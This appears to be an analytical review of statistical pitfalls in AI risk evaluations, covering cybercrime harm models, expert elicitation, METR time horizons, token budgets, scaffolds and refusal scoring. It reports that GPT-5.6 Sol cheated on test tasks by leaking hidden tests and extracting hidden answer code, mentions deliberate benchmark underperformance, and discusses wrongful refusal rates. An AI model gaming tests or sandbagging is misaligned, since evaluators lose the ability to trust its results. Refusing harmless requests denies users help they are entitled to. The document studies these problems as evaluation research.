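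| Product of the two scores | 0.827 | 0.808 |
| Correlation between the scores' errors | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 95% interval with the correlation | 0.787 to 0.867 | 0.768 to 0.847 |
| 95% interval assuming independence | 0.796 to 0.857 | 0.773 to 0.843 |
| Width understated by | 23.6% | 11.0% |

The second column comes from 1,000 simulated episodes in which one check authorises an agent's action and another verifies it afterwards. If a policy required a score of at least 0.77, the interval that assumes independence would lie entirely above 0.77, but the correct interval would not.

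Effects on single scores aren't always small either. In the simulated agent checks, a different version of the three measures gave intervals that were 12% to 20% too narrow within a single check. Because the effects vary this much in direction and size, evaluators should estimate the correlation whenever components share test items. This takes little extra work, since they can resample the items and recalculate everything together. The models in this study were simple classifiers, so its percentages don't apply to tests of advanced AI agents, but the formula applies to any smooth composite score.

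### Which average a decision needs

A product of uncertain quantities usually has a skewed distribution, with a long tail of high values. The median is the value that the total is equally likely to be above or below. The mean averages over all the possibilities, so the tail pulls it upwards. If the logarithm of the total follows a normal distribution with variance v,

mean = median × e^(v/2)

In the simulation of the four-stage attack, the mean (5.5%) is only modestly higher than the median (4.7%) because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Estimates of harm have no such ceiling. Suppose analysts give a 60% chance that an AI system would cause $10 million of harm a year, a 30% chance of $100 million and a 10% chance of $5 billion. The median is $10 million, but the mean is $536 million.

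A decision based on expected harm needs the mean. If a safeguard costs $100 million a year and prevents all the harm, it is worth more than five times its cost based on the mean, but it looks like a waste of money based on the median, which doesn't reflect the $5 billion case.

The mean is also harder to estimate than the median, because $500 million of the $536 million comes from the least likely case. If the chance of that case were 5% instead of 10%, with the other 5% moved to the mildest case, the mean would fall to $287 million and the median wouldn't change. A report should therefore give both figures, along with the chance of exceeding any level of harm the reader particularly wants to avoid.

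Multiplying best guesses gives neither the mean nor the median. When people give a best guess, they tend to report the most likely value, which statisticians call the mode. In the PERT distribution, which risk analysts often use for expert estimates,

mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose an expert's best guess is that 100 groups will attempt an attack, with a minimum of 50 and a maximum of 1,000. The mean is then 242. If the number of attempts per group and the damage per attack are equally skewed, the product of the three means is 14 times the product of the three best guesses.

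### Attack volume, success and harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a model of expected harm to compare AI companies' risk thresholds. For each kind of attack,

expected annual harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per successful attack

Anterola and colleagues first apply this formula to cybercrime without AI. They divide it into ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure, which together cause $500 billion of harm a year. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, which gives $100 billion.

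They then estimate the harm that AI would add if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview over the internet. For the same ransomware attacks, they assume that AI adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed, the rate from AISI's cyber range. That gives

5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

The ten kinds of attack total $67.9 billion a year. The table shows how this total changes when one assumption is varied at a time. Anterola and colleagues report the first seven results, and the last three follow from their formula.

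| Assumption | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
| AI-based defences prevent half the added harm from common attacks | $43.1 billion |
| AI-based defences prevent all of it | $18.25 billion |
| The model completes 2 of 10 range runs instead of 6 | $55.9 billion |
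| The model completes none | $49.9 billion |
| The true completion rate is 26% (lower 95% limit for 6 of 10) | $58 billion |
| The true completion rate is 88% (upper 95% limit) | $76 billion |
| AI also helps existing attackers succeed more often | $164 billion |

The $500 billion baseline has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti estimated it by reviewing 27 earlier figures and combining British and American victim surveys with data on security spending. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound because many victims never report a crime.

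Every dollar figure in the model is proportional to the baseline, so uncertainty in the baseline alone makes the total uncertain by a factor of ten. The cyber range result, the calculation's only direct measurement of the AI model's capability, affects the total far less. Even an AI model that never completed the range would add $49.9 billion, because 73% of the central total comes from common attacks such as phishing and email fraud, which the range doesn't test. More range runs would therefore do very little to reduce the total's uncertainty.

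The authors acknowledge that they assumed most of the other inputs, including the number of extra attempts, nearly all the success rates and the effect of restricting access. They also adjusted the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the large share from common attacks is a modelling choice rather than a finding.

The last row of the table shows how much a structural choice can matter. The model applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts that AI makes possible. If criminals who already carry out these attacks also used AI, their success rate for ransomware against large companies might rise from 50% to 60%, which would add another $20 billion. Making the same change for all six attack types where the paper assumes a higher success rate brings the total to about $164 billion.

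Anterola and colleagues compare their totals with a reference level of $1 billion a year, taken from a California law on catastrophic AI risks. The law's figure applies to a single incident, so they use it only as a rough guide. Their firmest conclusion is that the total for public access to such a model would exceed this level. This holds across the whole range of baselines, but it follows almost directly from the assumptions. With a $500 billion baseline, AI has to increase cybercrime by only 0.2% to add $1 billion, and they assume increases of 10% to 20% in the number of common attacks.

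The conclusion about restricted access is much weaker. If the developer allowed only vetted customers to use the model, the estimated added harm would be $0.32 billion, with a range of $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion across the baselines. These figures assume that vetting reduces exposure to the least skilled attackers to 0.1% of its public level and exposure to the most capable states to 9%. No measurements support either number, and if the assumed exposures were all about three times too low, the central estimate would exceed $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues sensibly describe the result as a target for auditors to check.

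A sensitivity table of this kind changes one input and holds the rest fixed, so it can't show the combined uncertainty. Suppose each of the three inputs multiplied in the formula could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 6.7 at the same level of confidence, or by a factor of 27 if they are perfectly correlated. Anterola and colleagues leave a full Monte Carlo simulation for later work, so their totals have no overall uncertainty interval.

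### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, have developed risk models that carry experts' uncertainty through to the total. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, counts their papers among the few that provide a methodological foundation for modelling AI-enabled risks.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) began with a pilot on one step of an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with a language model's help. The experts saw five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking-competition problems. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve these tasks. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest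 one the model could solve.

The organisers told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%. The experts disagreed widely, but their estimates averaged 30% to 35% for the models of the time and 40% to 65% for models that could solve the hardest tasks. Seven experts answered every question, and the team excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. With a sample this small, the upward trend is more believable than any of the percentages.

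*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to whole attacks. Each expert gives a best guess for each input, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts can revise their answers after discussing their reasons with each other. The researchers then fit a beta distribution to each probability and a PERT distribution to each quantity, such as the number of attackers, and run a Monte Carlo simulation.

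Each round of the simulation takes all its values from the same expert, which keeps correlated opinions together. Suppose an attack has three steps, and one expert gives each step an 80% chance of success while another gives each 20%. Their overall chances of success are 51% and 0.8%, which average 26%. If the simulation drew each step from a randomly chosen expert, the average would be only 12.5%, and many rounds would use a combination of values that neither expert gave.

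The method leaves out other correlations, such as the possibility that more criminals might attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues also point out that poor elicitation, or a model deliberately underperforming on the benchmarks, would make every estimate too low at once. They expect that including this possibility would affect the result more than any other parameter.

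The team's cyber report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (cited in some papers as Barrett et al.), covers nine kinds of attack. Nine human experts estimated the effects of AI on one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. In each round, every expert had to give 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten inputs at each of five levels of AI capability.

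Murray and colleagues found much more disagreement about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Part of this difference may arise because a probability can't exceed 100%. Disagreement also grew as the assumed AI became more capable.

The experts' stated ranges also weren't a reliable guide to who was likely to be wrong. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. Some experts were probably overconfident, although being far from the average doesn't prove that someone is wrong.

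For the other eight attacks, a language model simulated five different cybersecurity experts. On the attack that both groups assessed, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied. Despite the close agreement on probabilities, the human experts' estimate of how much AI would raise total harm was sometimes more than ten times higher than the model's. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another, which a reader could mistake for better knowledge.

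The human estimates show how much the mean and median can differ. The mean of the total lay above the middle half of the simulated results, so the total was below its mean in more than three quarters of the rounds. If the distribution were lognormal, the mean would have to be at least 2.5 times the median.

Skewness also affected the comparison between attacks with and without AI. The report estimates that current AI increases expected harm for seven of the nine attacks and reduces it for two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. Some of the simulated experts argued that AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also attribute the reductions to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those for attacks without AI and so lowered the mean.

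The PERT formula shows how this can happen. With a most likely value of 100 and a range of 50 to 1,000, the mean is 242. If an estimator thinks AI raises the most likely value to 110 but gives a range of 80 to 150, the mean falls to 112. The mean more than halves even though the most likely value rises by 10%. A negative effect of AI in such a model may come from a narrower range, so this should be checked before anyone looks for a real-world explanation.

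The experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about average values. Murray and colleagues warn that this probably also makes the total too low when rare disasters cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those disasters separately.

### The charge of false precision

One objection to all these models is that they turn guesses into precise-looking numbers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives a central estimate of $67.90 billion, although uncertainty in the baseline alone could make it five times smaller or twice as large. Simulation can make this problem worse, because a million rounds produce a smooth curve with exact percentiles but add no evidence to what nine experts, or one language model in five roles, have supplied.

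Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree and correct each other. Their results support this, since the experts in their exercise disagreed most about how many people would attack and how much damage they would do. A group that had only agreed that the risk was "significant" might never have discovered this.

Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and no increase appears, its authors have to review it, whereas almost any outcome is compatible with a prediction of "significant" harm. This test will be difficult in practice because AI capabilities and cybercrime are changing at the same time, and the team accepts that a change in crime will be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI.

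Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert would notice bad estimates. They gave a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging but shows little, because only one person took part and the test didn't measure whether experts can tell a reasonable estimate from one that is moderately wrong.

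These replies justify publishing inputs and ranges, but not relying on the total. The same research team has been inconsistent about how far the total can be trusted. Its methodology paper claims that the approach can support overall conclusions with high confidence, but its cyber report calls the results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. The cyber report's position fits the evidence better, particularly because eight of the nine models rely on simulated experts to estimate the effects of AI.

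People also tend to repeat numbers without the warnings attached to them. Anterola and colleagues calculated a success rate of 0.084 from borrowed ransomware figures. They called it a placeholder and kept it out of their harm totals, but a less careful author could have copied it without the explanation.

Developers who refuse to give numbers are still guessing. A developer that releases a model to the public has implicitly judged the expected harm to be acceptable, and outsiders can't check an unstated judgement. An explicit range is better, provided it is wide enough and evaluators are willing to let it be inconclusive. In the four-stage example, an interval of 1.1% to 22% can't settle whether the agent is below a 10% threshold. Reporting this gives the decision-maker a good reason to pay for more runs at the fourth stage.

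## How much do boundary choices move the figure?

Changing the evaluation boundary, or analysing the same results differently, can change a headline score by more than readers would expect from its confidence interval. METR's time horizon is the best-documented example, because METR publishes its data and has tested many of the alternatives itself.

### How METR turns passes and failures into hours

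METR's test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures how long a task takes a person by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has finished the task, a researcher usually estimates its length. An AI agent attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

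In a reanalysis from March 2026, METR sets out the logistic curve that it fits to each agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and the fit has to find h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the task length at which the predicted success rate is p gives

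p horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 50% horizon is therefore h, and

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. If β were 1, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of three hours. Because the curve has only two parameters, the 50% horizon and β determine the 80% horizon. As one of the method's designers explains in a post for METR, an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

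A 12-hour horizon means that an agent is predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people do, and their chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed every attempt at another third. The horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks of each length are in the suite.

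METR's confidence intervals allow for this by resampling groups of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra works at METR and doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the interval's upper limit depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that its measurements above that length are unreliable.

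### A better performance with a shorter horizon

Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. To see how much these failures mattered, METR changed the data so that the model solved every task that takes a person under 15 minutes. Although this is strictly better performance, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

The two fitted curves show why. The table gives the success rates they predict, with slopes worked back from METR's horizons.

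| Human time for the task | Actual results (β ≈ 0.6) | All short tasks solved (β ≈ 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most likely, and this method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. A single failure on a one-minute task lowers the log-likelihood by about 6 on the steeper curve and about 4 on the shallower one, so a few careless failures are enough to flatten the curve. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has too few long tasks to offset this. Once METR removed the failures, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

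This creates an odd incentive if a regulator sets a threshold of, say, ten hours, because a developer could bring a model like Opus 4.6 back under it by making the model more reliable on easy tasks. Among the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial reduction, probably because it was the closest to the end of the suite, but risk thresholds are meant for models near that end.

An error in METR's own code had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Fixing the error lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

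### Tasks, curves and human times

The table shows how other choices change the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. The "same slope" figure is back-calculated from METR's noise-adjusted results, and the range for capped task lengths comes from applying METR's typical reduction for recent models.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard analysis | 11 h 59 min |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 h |
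| Same slope for every AI model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Corrected for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noisy human times | 5 h 20 min |
| As above, with success capped at 99.5% | 5 h 9 min |

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. For most models, leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it lowers the horizon by 40%, or nearly five hours, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research tasks. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of these tasks and from 25% to 100% on another. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR thinks the high scores are probably legitimate, because RE-Bench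 rewards optimization and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at it.

METR also tried eleven alternatives to its standard curve. For Opus 4.6, the highest and lowest 50% horizons among the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. To test the curves' predictions, METR repeatedly left out one family of similar tasks, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best, although several others came close. On this evidence, estimating a separate slope for each model adds little to METR's standard analysis, and the shorter horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes is at least as well supported as the standard estimate.

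The human times are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. Because of this noise, the tasks with the longest recorded times will tend to be ones whose lengths METR has overestimated, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

METR estimated the size of this effect by adding extra random noise to the task lengths, refitting the horizon on 200 noisy datasets at each noise level, and measuring how much the horizon grew. For Opus 4.6, the fitted trend implies that doubling the noise variance raises the horizon by about 56%. Extending the trend back to zero noise means dividing the original 12 hours by 1.56, which gives 7 hours 38 minutes. This correction is rough because METR can't observe results with less noise than the data already contain.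 METR says the true reduction for frontier models could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

Other choices would make the horizons longer. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. However, someone who gives up after eight hours would have needed more than eight hours to finish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that including these attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Using the ordinary mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would also raise the average task length by about 25%.

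ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time, the time it takes for the frontier horizon to double, was much more stable than the horizons, moving by less than 10% in every variation. This is mostly because an error that multiplies every horizon by k adds ln k to each logarithm and leaves the slope of the trend unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with task length. If METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, for instance, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular, and the trend would change as well as the horizons.

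Even if human times were measured perfectly, equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) let a task's difficulty for an AI follow a flexible curve instead of rising in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Across METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, difficulty was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1. Most of that rise crosses the flat region, so the gap in ability was probably smaller than a factor of ten suggests.

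### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The rule for success had a much larger effect when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol planted code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

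| Scoring of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, and the suite's longest task takes less than 30 hours. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

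The three rules estimate different things. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four runs in which it cheats. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 30%, leaving them out gives 50%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. The 30% is how often the agent does the task properly when cheating is possible. It may underestimate ability, since an agent that cheated might also have been able to do the task properly. The 70% is how often the agent gets the checker to accept its answer, whether or not it cheats.

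The 50% figure would estimate honest ability if the agent cheated at random, which is unlikely. An agent has more reason to cheat on tasks it can't otherwise do, and if it cheats more on those, the remaining runs overstate its ability. Excluding the runs with cheating also removed all the data on several of METR's most informative long tasks, which is most of the reason the interval is so wide.

For a threshold on automated AI research, the first rule is the best of the three, because reading the hidden answers to a test doesn't help anyone build a better model. For a threshold on hacking, the cheating could be evidence of the dangerous ability. Closing the loophole and running the task again is better than any scoring rule. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might help.

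On risk, METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and gave the time horizon little weight. OpenAI had to approve the published account, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Compute budgets

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. An agent can therefore fail a task that it could have completed with a higher limit. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI raised these limits on several benchmarks and measured how the scores changed.

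On AISI's short hacking tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the frontier 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. About 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them. On software engineering benchmarks, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an exploit.

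The effect is so large on long tasks because they use more tokens. AISI found that the smallest number of tokens used in a successful run is proportional to the time a person needs for the task, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person a minute uses thousands of tokens, and one that takes an hour uses millions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tasks determine a strong model's horizon. If tokens had been the only obstacle, 20 times as many should have extended the horizon at least 20-fold. It grew about 7-fold, so other weaknesses must also have limited the agents.

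The fitted trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had previously estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget. If the trend were 60% steeper than that, the horizon would double every 2.9 months, although the earlier estimate covers a slightly longer period. The trend is steeper with the larger budget because newer models make better use of extra tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with the smaller budget to about 4 hours with the larger one, and AISI found that the gap to older models widened.

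A tight token limit holds back new models more than old ones, so forecasts based on a fixed budget may underestimate the rate of progress as well as the current level of capabilities. Converting human times differently has less effect on the trend, because it shifts all the horizons by a similar factor.

The right budget depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A test against a risk threshold should allow what a determined attacker could afford, and that amount grows as tokens become cheaper. When comparing models for ordinary use, an evaluator might prefer to give each the same amount of money. AISI recommends reporting the whole curve of performance against budget. An evaluator can run the agent once with a high limit and count the successes that came before each lower limit, though an agent that knew it had a small budget might have worked differently. If the curve is still rising at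 the highest limit, the score there is a lower bound.

### The software around the model

The scaffold around a model is also part of the evaluation boundary. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds change how safe a model appears. Gringras published the hypotheses and main methods before giving six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. The analysis covered 60,112 scored answers on four benchmarks, which measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) and whether the model refuses the right requests.

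| Scaffold | How it works | Change in safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticizes the first answer, which the first copy may revise | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers | −7.3 points (95% interval −8.1 to −6.4) |

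The first two effects fall within the two-point margin that Gringras set in advance for differences too small to matter. The map-reduce effect amounts to one more unsafe answer per 14 questions.

However, map-reduce didn't necessarily make the models less safe. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and splitting a question into parts usually removed the answer options. The copies of the model working on each part then had to answer an open-ended question, and only the final step matched their work to the options.

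In a separate experiment, switching the same items from multiple-choice to open-ended questions raised the score for resisting sycophancy by 19.6 points and the score on social bias by 4.8 points, but lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 9.2 points. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in the multiple-choice version and Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one, so the choice of format could decide which model a buyer considers safer. The format may not explain all of these differences, because a program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones.

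The average effects also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8 points. An evaluator therefore can't use a scaffold's effect on one model to correct the scores of others.

These results come from simple scaffolds without web search or other outside tools, and the benchmarks don't cover dangerous capabilities. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. He reports that the map-reduce effect remains when he leaves Opus out, and he asks for an independent team to repeat the study with software built with a different model.

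### METR's reply and its critics

METR found in its March reanalysis that most of the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, but generally left them within the published confidence intervals. It considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in either direction, and the intervals already include this. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite and different test software in January, the new estimates for 14 models also generally fell within the old intervals.

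This is a fair defence against treating one alternative analysis as a refutation, but it is weaker when several alternatives are combined. For Opus 4.6, restricting the suite to private tasks, correcting for noisy human times and capping success at 99.5% together gave a horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes, just below the interval's lower limit of 5.3 hours. METR calculated that interval for the full suite, so the small difference means little. But staying inside the interval is also an easy test to pass, because it is wide enough to include horizons of both 6 and 60 hours.

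The METR designer who wrote about the method's limitations likewise says he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and he considers the long-run trend more important than individual scores.

The outside critics mostly challenge what the horizon means. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are too artificial and the sample of human testers too small and biased for the benchmark to show much about real work. METR acknowledges much of the first point. Its tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, and they don't involve other people. The testers it hires also lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day, so they probably take longer. The confidence interval doesn't account for the artificial tasks or the testers' lack of background knowledge.

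Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with AI companies' internal data and concludes that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of these data. In October, the company's agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight.

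A logistic curve through the middle of those two ranges crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours. This crude estimate from two points is far below METR's standard figure of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap may come from the human times, because an OpenAI researcher who knows the company's code would finish the same work faster than a newcomer. The kind of task also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

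OpenAI's data support Naam's point about the level of the horizon better than his point about its growth. In March, the success rates for the same two ranges were 23% and 13%, which gives a horizon of about 50 minutes by the same calculation. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months, doubling roughly every five months. Naam reports much slower growth than the forecasts predicted, but he uses the 80% horizon and only the period from June to October.

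METR has since widened its task suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful. These results support both the critics' view that a horizon for checkable software tasks doesn't carry over to other research work and METR's view that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve.

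### Reporting every defensible choice

Evaluators can show how much their choices matter with a specification curve analysis. They first list, preferably before seeing the data, the choices an analyst could reasonably make. They then run the analysis with every combination of those choices and show all the results in order of size. Readers can see whether a conclusion holds for every combination or depends on a particular choice.

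Gringras did this for his study of scaffolds. In his main analysis, he varied which benchmarks and models to include and how to treat unreadable answers, which gave 18 combinations. Map-reduce had a significant effect in all of them. In an exploratory analysis, he varied nine choices across five models, which gave 384 combinations. The scaffold with a critic significantly improved safety in 74.2% of these, although he had found a reduction of 0.8 points in the main analysis. A researcher who reported only one combination could have presented the critic as either helpful or slightly harmful. The grading method had an especially large effect. Replacing the language model that graded refusals with a simple keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

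The combinations in a specification curve are not random draws, so the range of their results, unlike a confidence interval, has no guaranteed rate of containing the true value. The 74.2% also isn't the probability that the critic helps, because such a share depends on which analyses the evaluator includes. If five of ten analyses put a model above a risk threshold, adding five near-copies of one of those five raises the share from 50% to 67% without any new evidence.

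The range of results across analyses can be much narrower than the confidence interval, because the analyses all use the same tasks and runs and so share the same chance errors. For Opus 4.6, the analyses in the table of 50% horizons gave between about 5 and 12 hours. Someone who mistook this range for a confidence interval would rule out a horizon of 20 hours, although METR's interval extends to 66. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the range is wider than the interval from the standard analysis. The three treatments of cheating gave horizons from 11.3 to over 270 hours, while the standard interval ended at 40. An evaluator should therefore calculate a separate confidence interval for each important choice. The true value can still lie outside all these intervals if the analyses share a fault, such as weak elicitation or unrealistic tasks.

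A range makes most sense when all the analyses estimate the same quantity, as METR's alternative curves do. Horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens measure different quantities, as do horizons with and without cheating. Averaging them, or presenting them as the two ends of one uncertainty range, would suggest a disagreement that more data could settle. An evaluator checking a threshold has to decide which quantity the threshold refers to.

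## What is lost when different behaviours are combined in one score?

There is no single correct way to combine scores for separate behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Evaluators have to decide how much each behaviour counts and how far a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. Two evaluators with the same data can therefore rank the same systems in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

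### Refusals and the mix of test items

Suppose system A wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests and complies with 20% of harmful ones. System B wrongly refuses 12% of harmless requests and complies with 4% of harmful ones. The simplest composite score is the overall error rate. If h is the share of test items that are harmless,

A's error rate = 0.02h + 0.20(1 − h)

B's error rate = 0.12h + 0.04(1 − h)

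A makes fewer errors than B when 80% of the items are harmless (5.6% against 10.4%), but more when 20% are harmless (16.4% against 5.6%). The ranking changes when about 62% of the items are harmless (h = 0.16/0.26). An evaluator can therefore change which system scores better by adding harmless prompts to the test, even though neither system behaves differently.

The same reversal occurs in real results. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 AI systems on 2,400 hazardous science questions and 600 harmless ones that use the same alarming vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B refused 17.7% of the hazardous questions and 6.8% of the harmless ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus refused 79.1% and 56.8%. Pooling all 3,000 questions would give error rates of 67% for Llama and 28% for Qwen. With 2,400 harmless questions and 600 hazardous ones, the error rates would be 22% and 50%. *SciHazard*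 avoids the problem by reporting wrongful refusals in a separate column.

Harmful requests are rare in real use, so an error rate weighted by ordinary traffic measures helpfulness almost exclusively. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, system A's error rate is 2.0%. If A complied with every harmful request instead of a fifth of them, its error rate would rise only to 2.1%.

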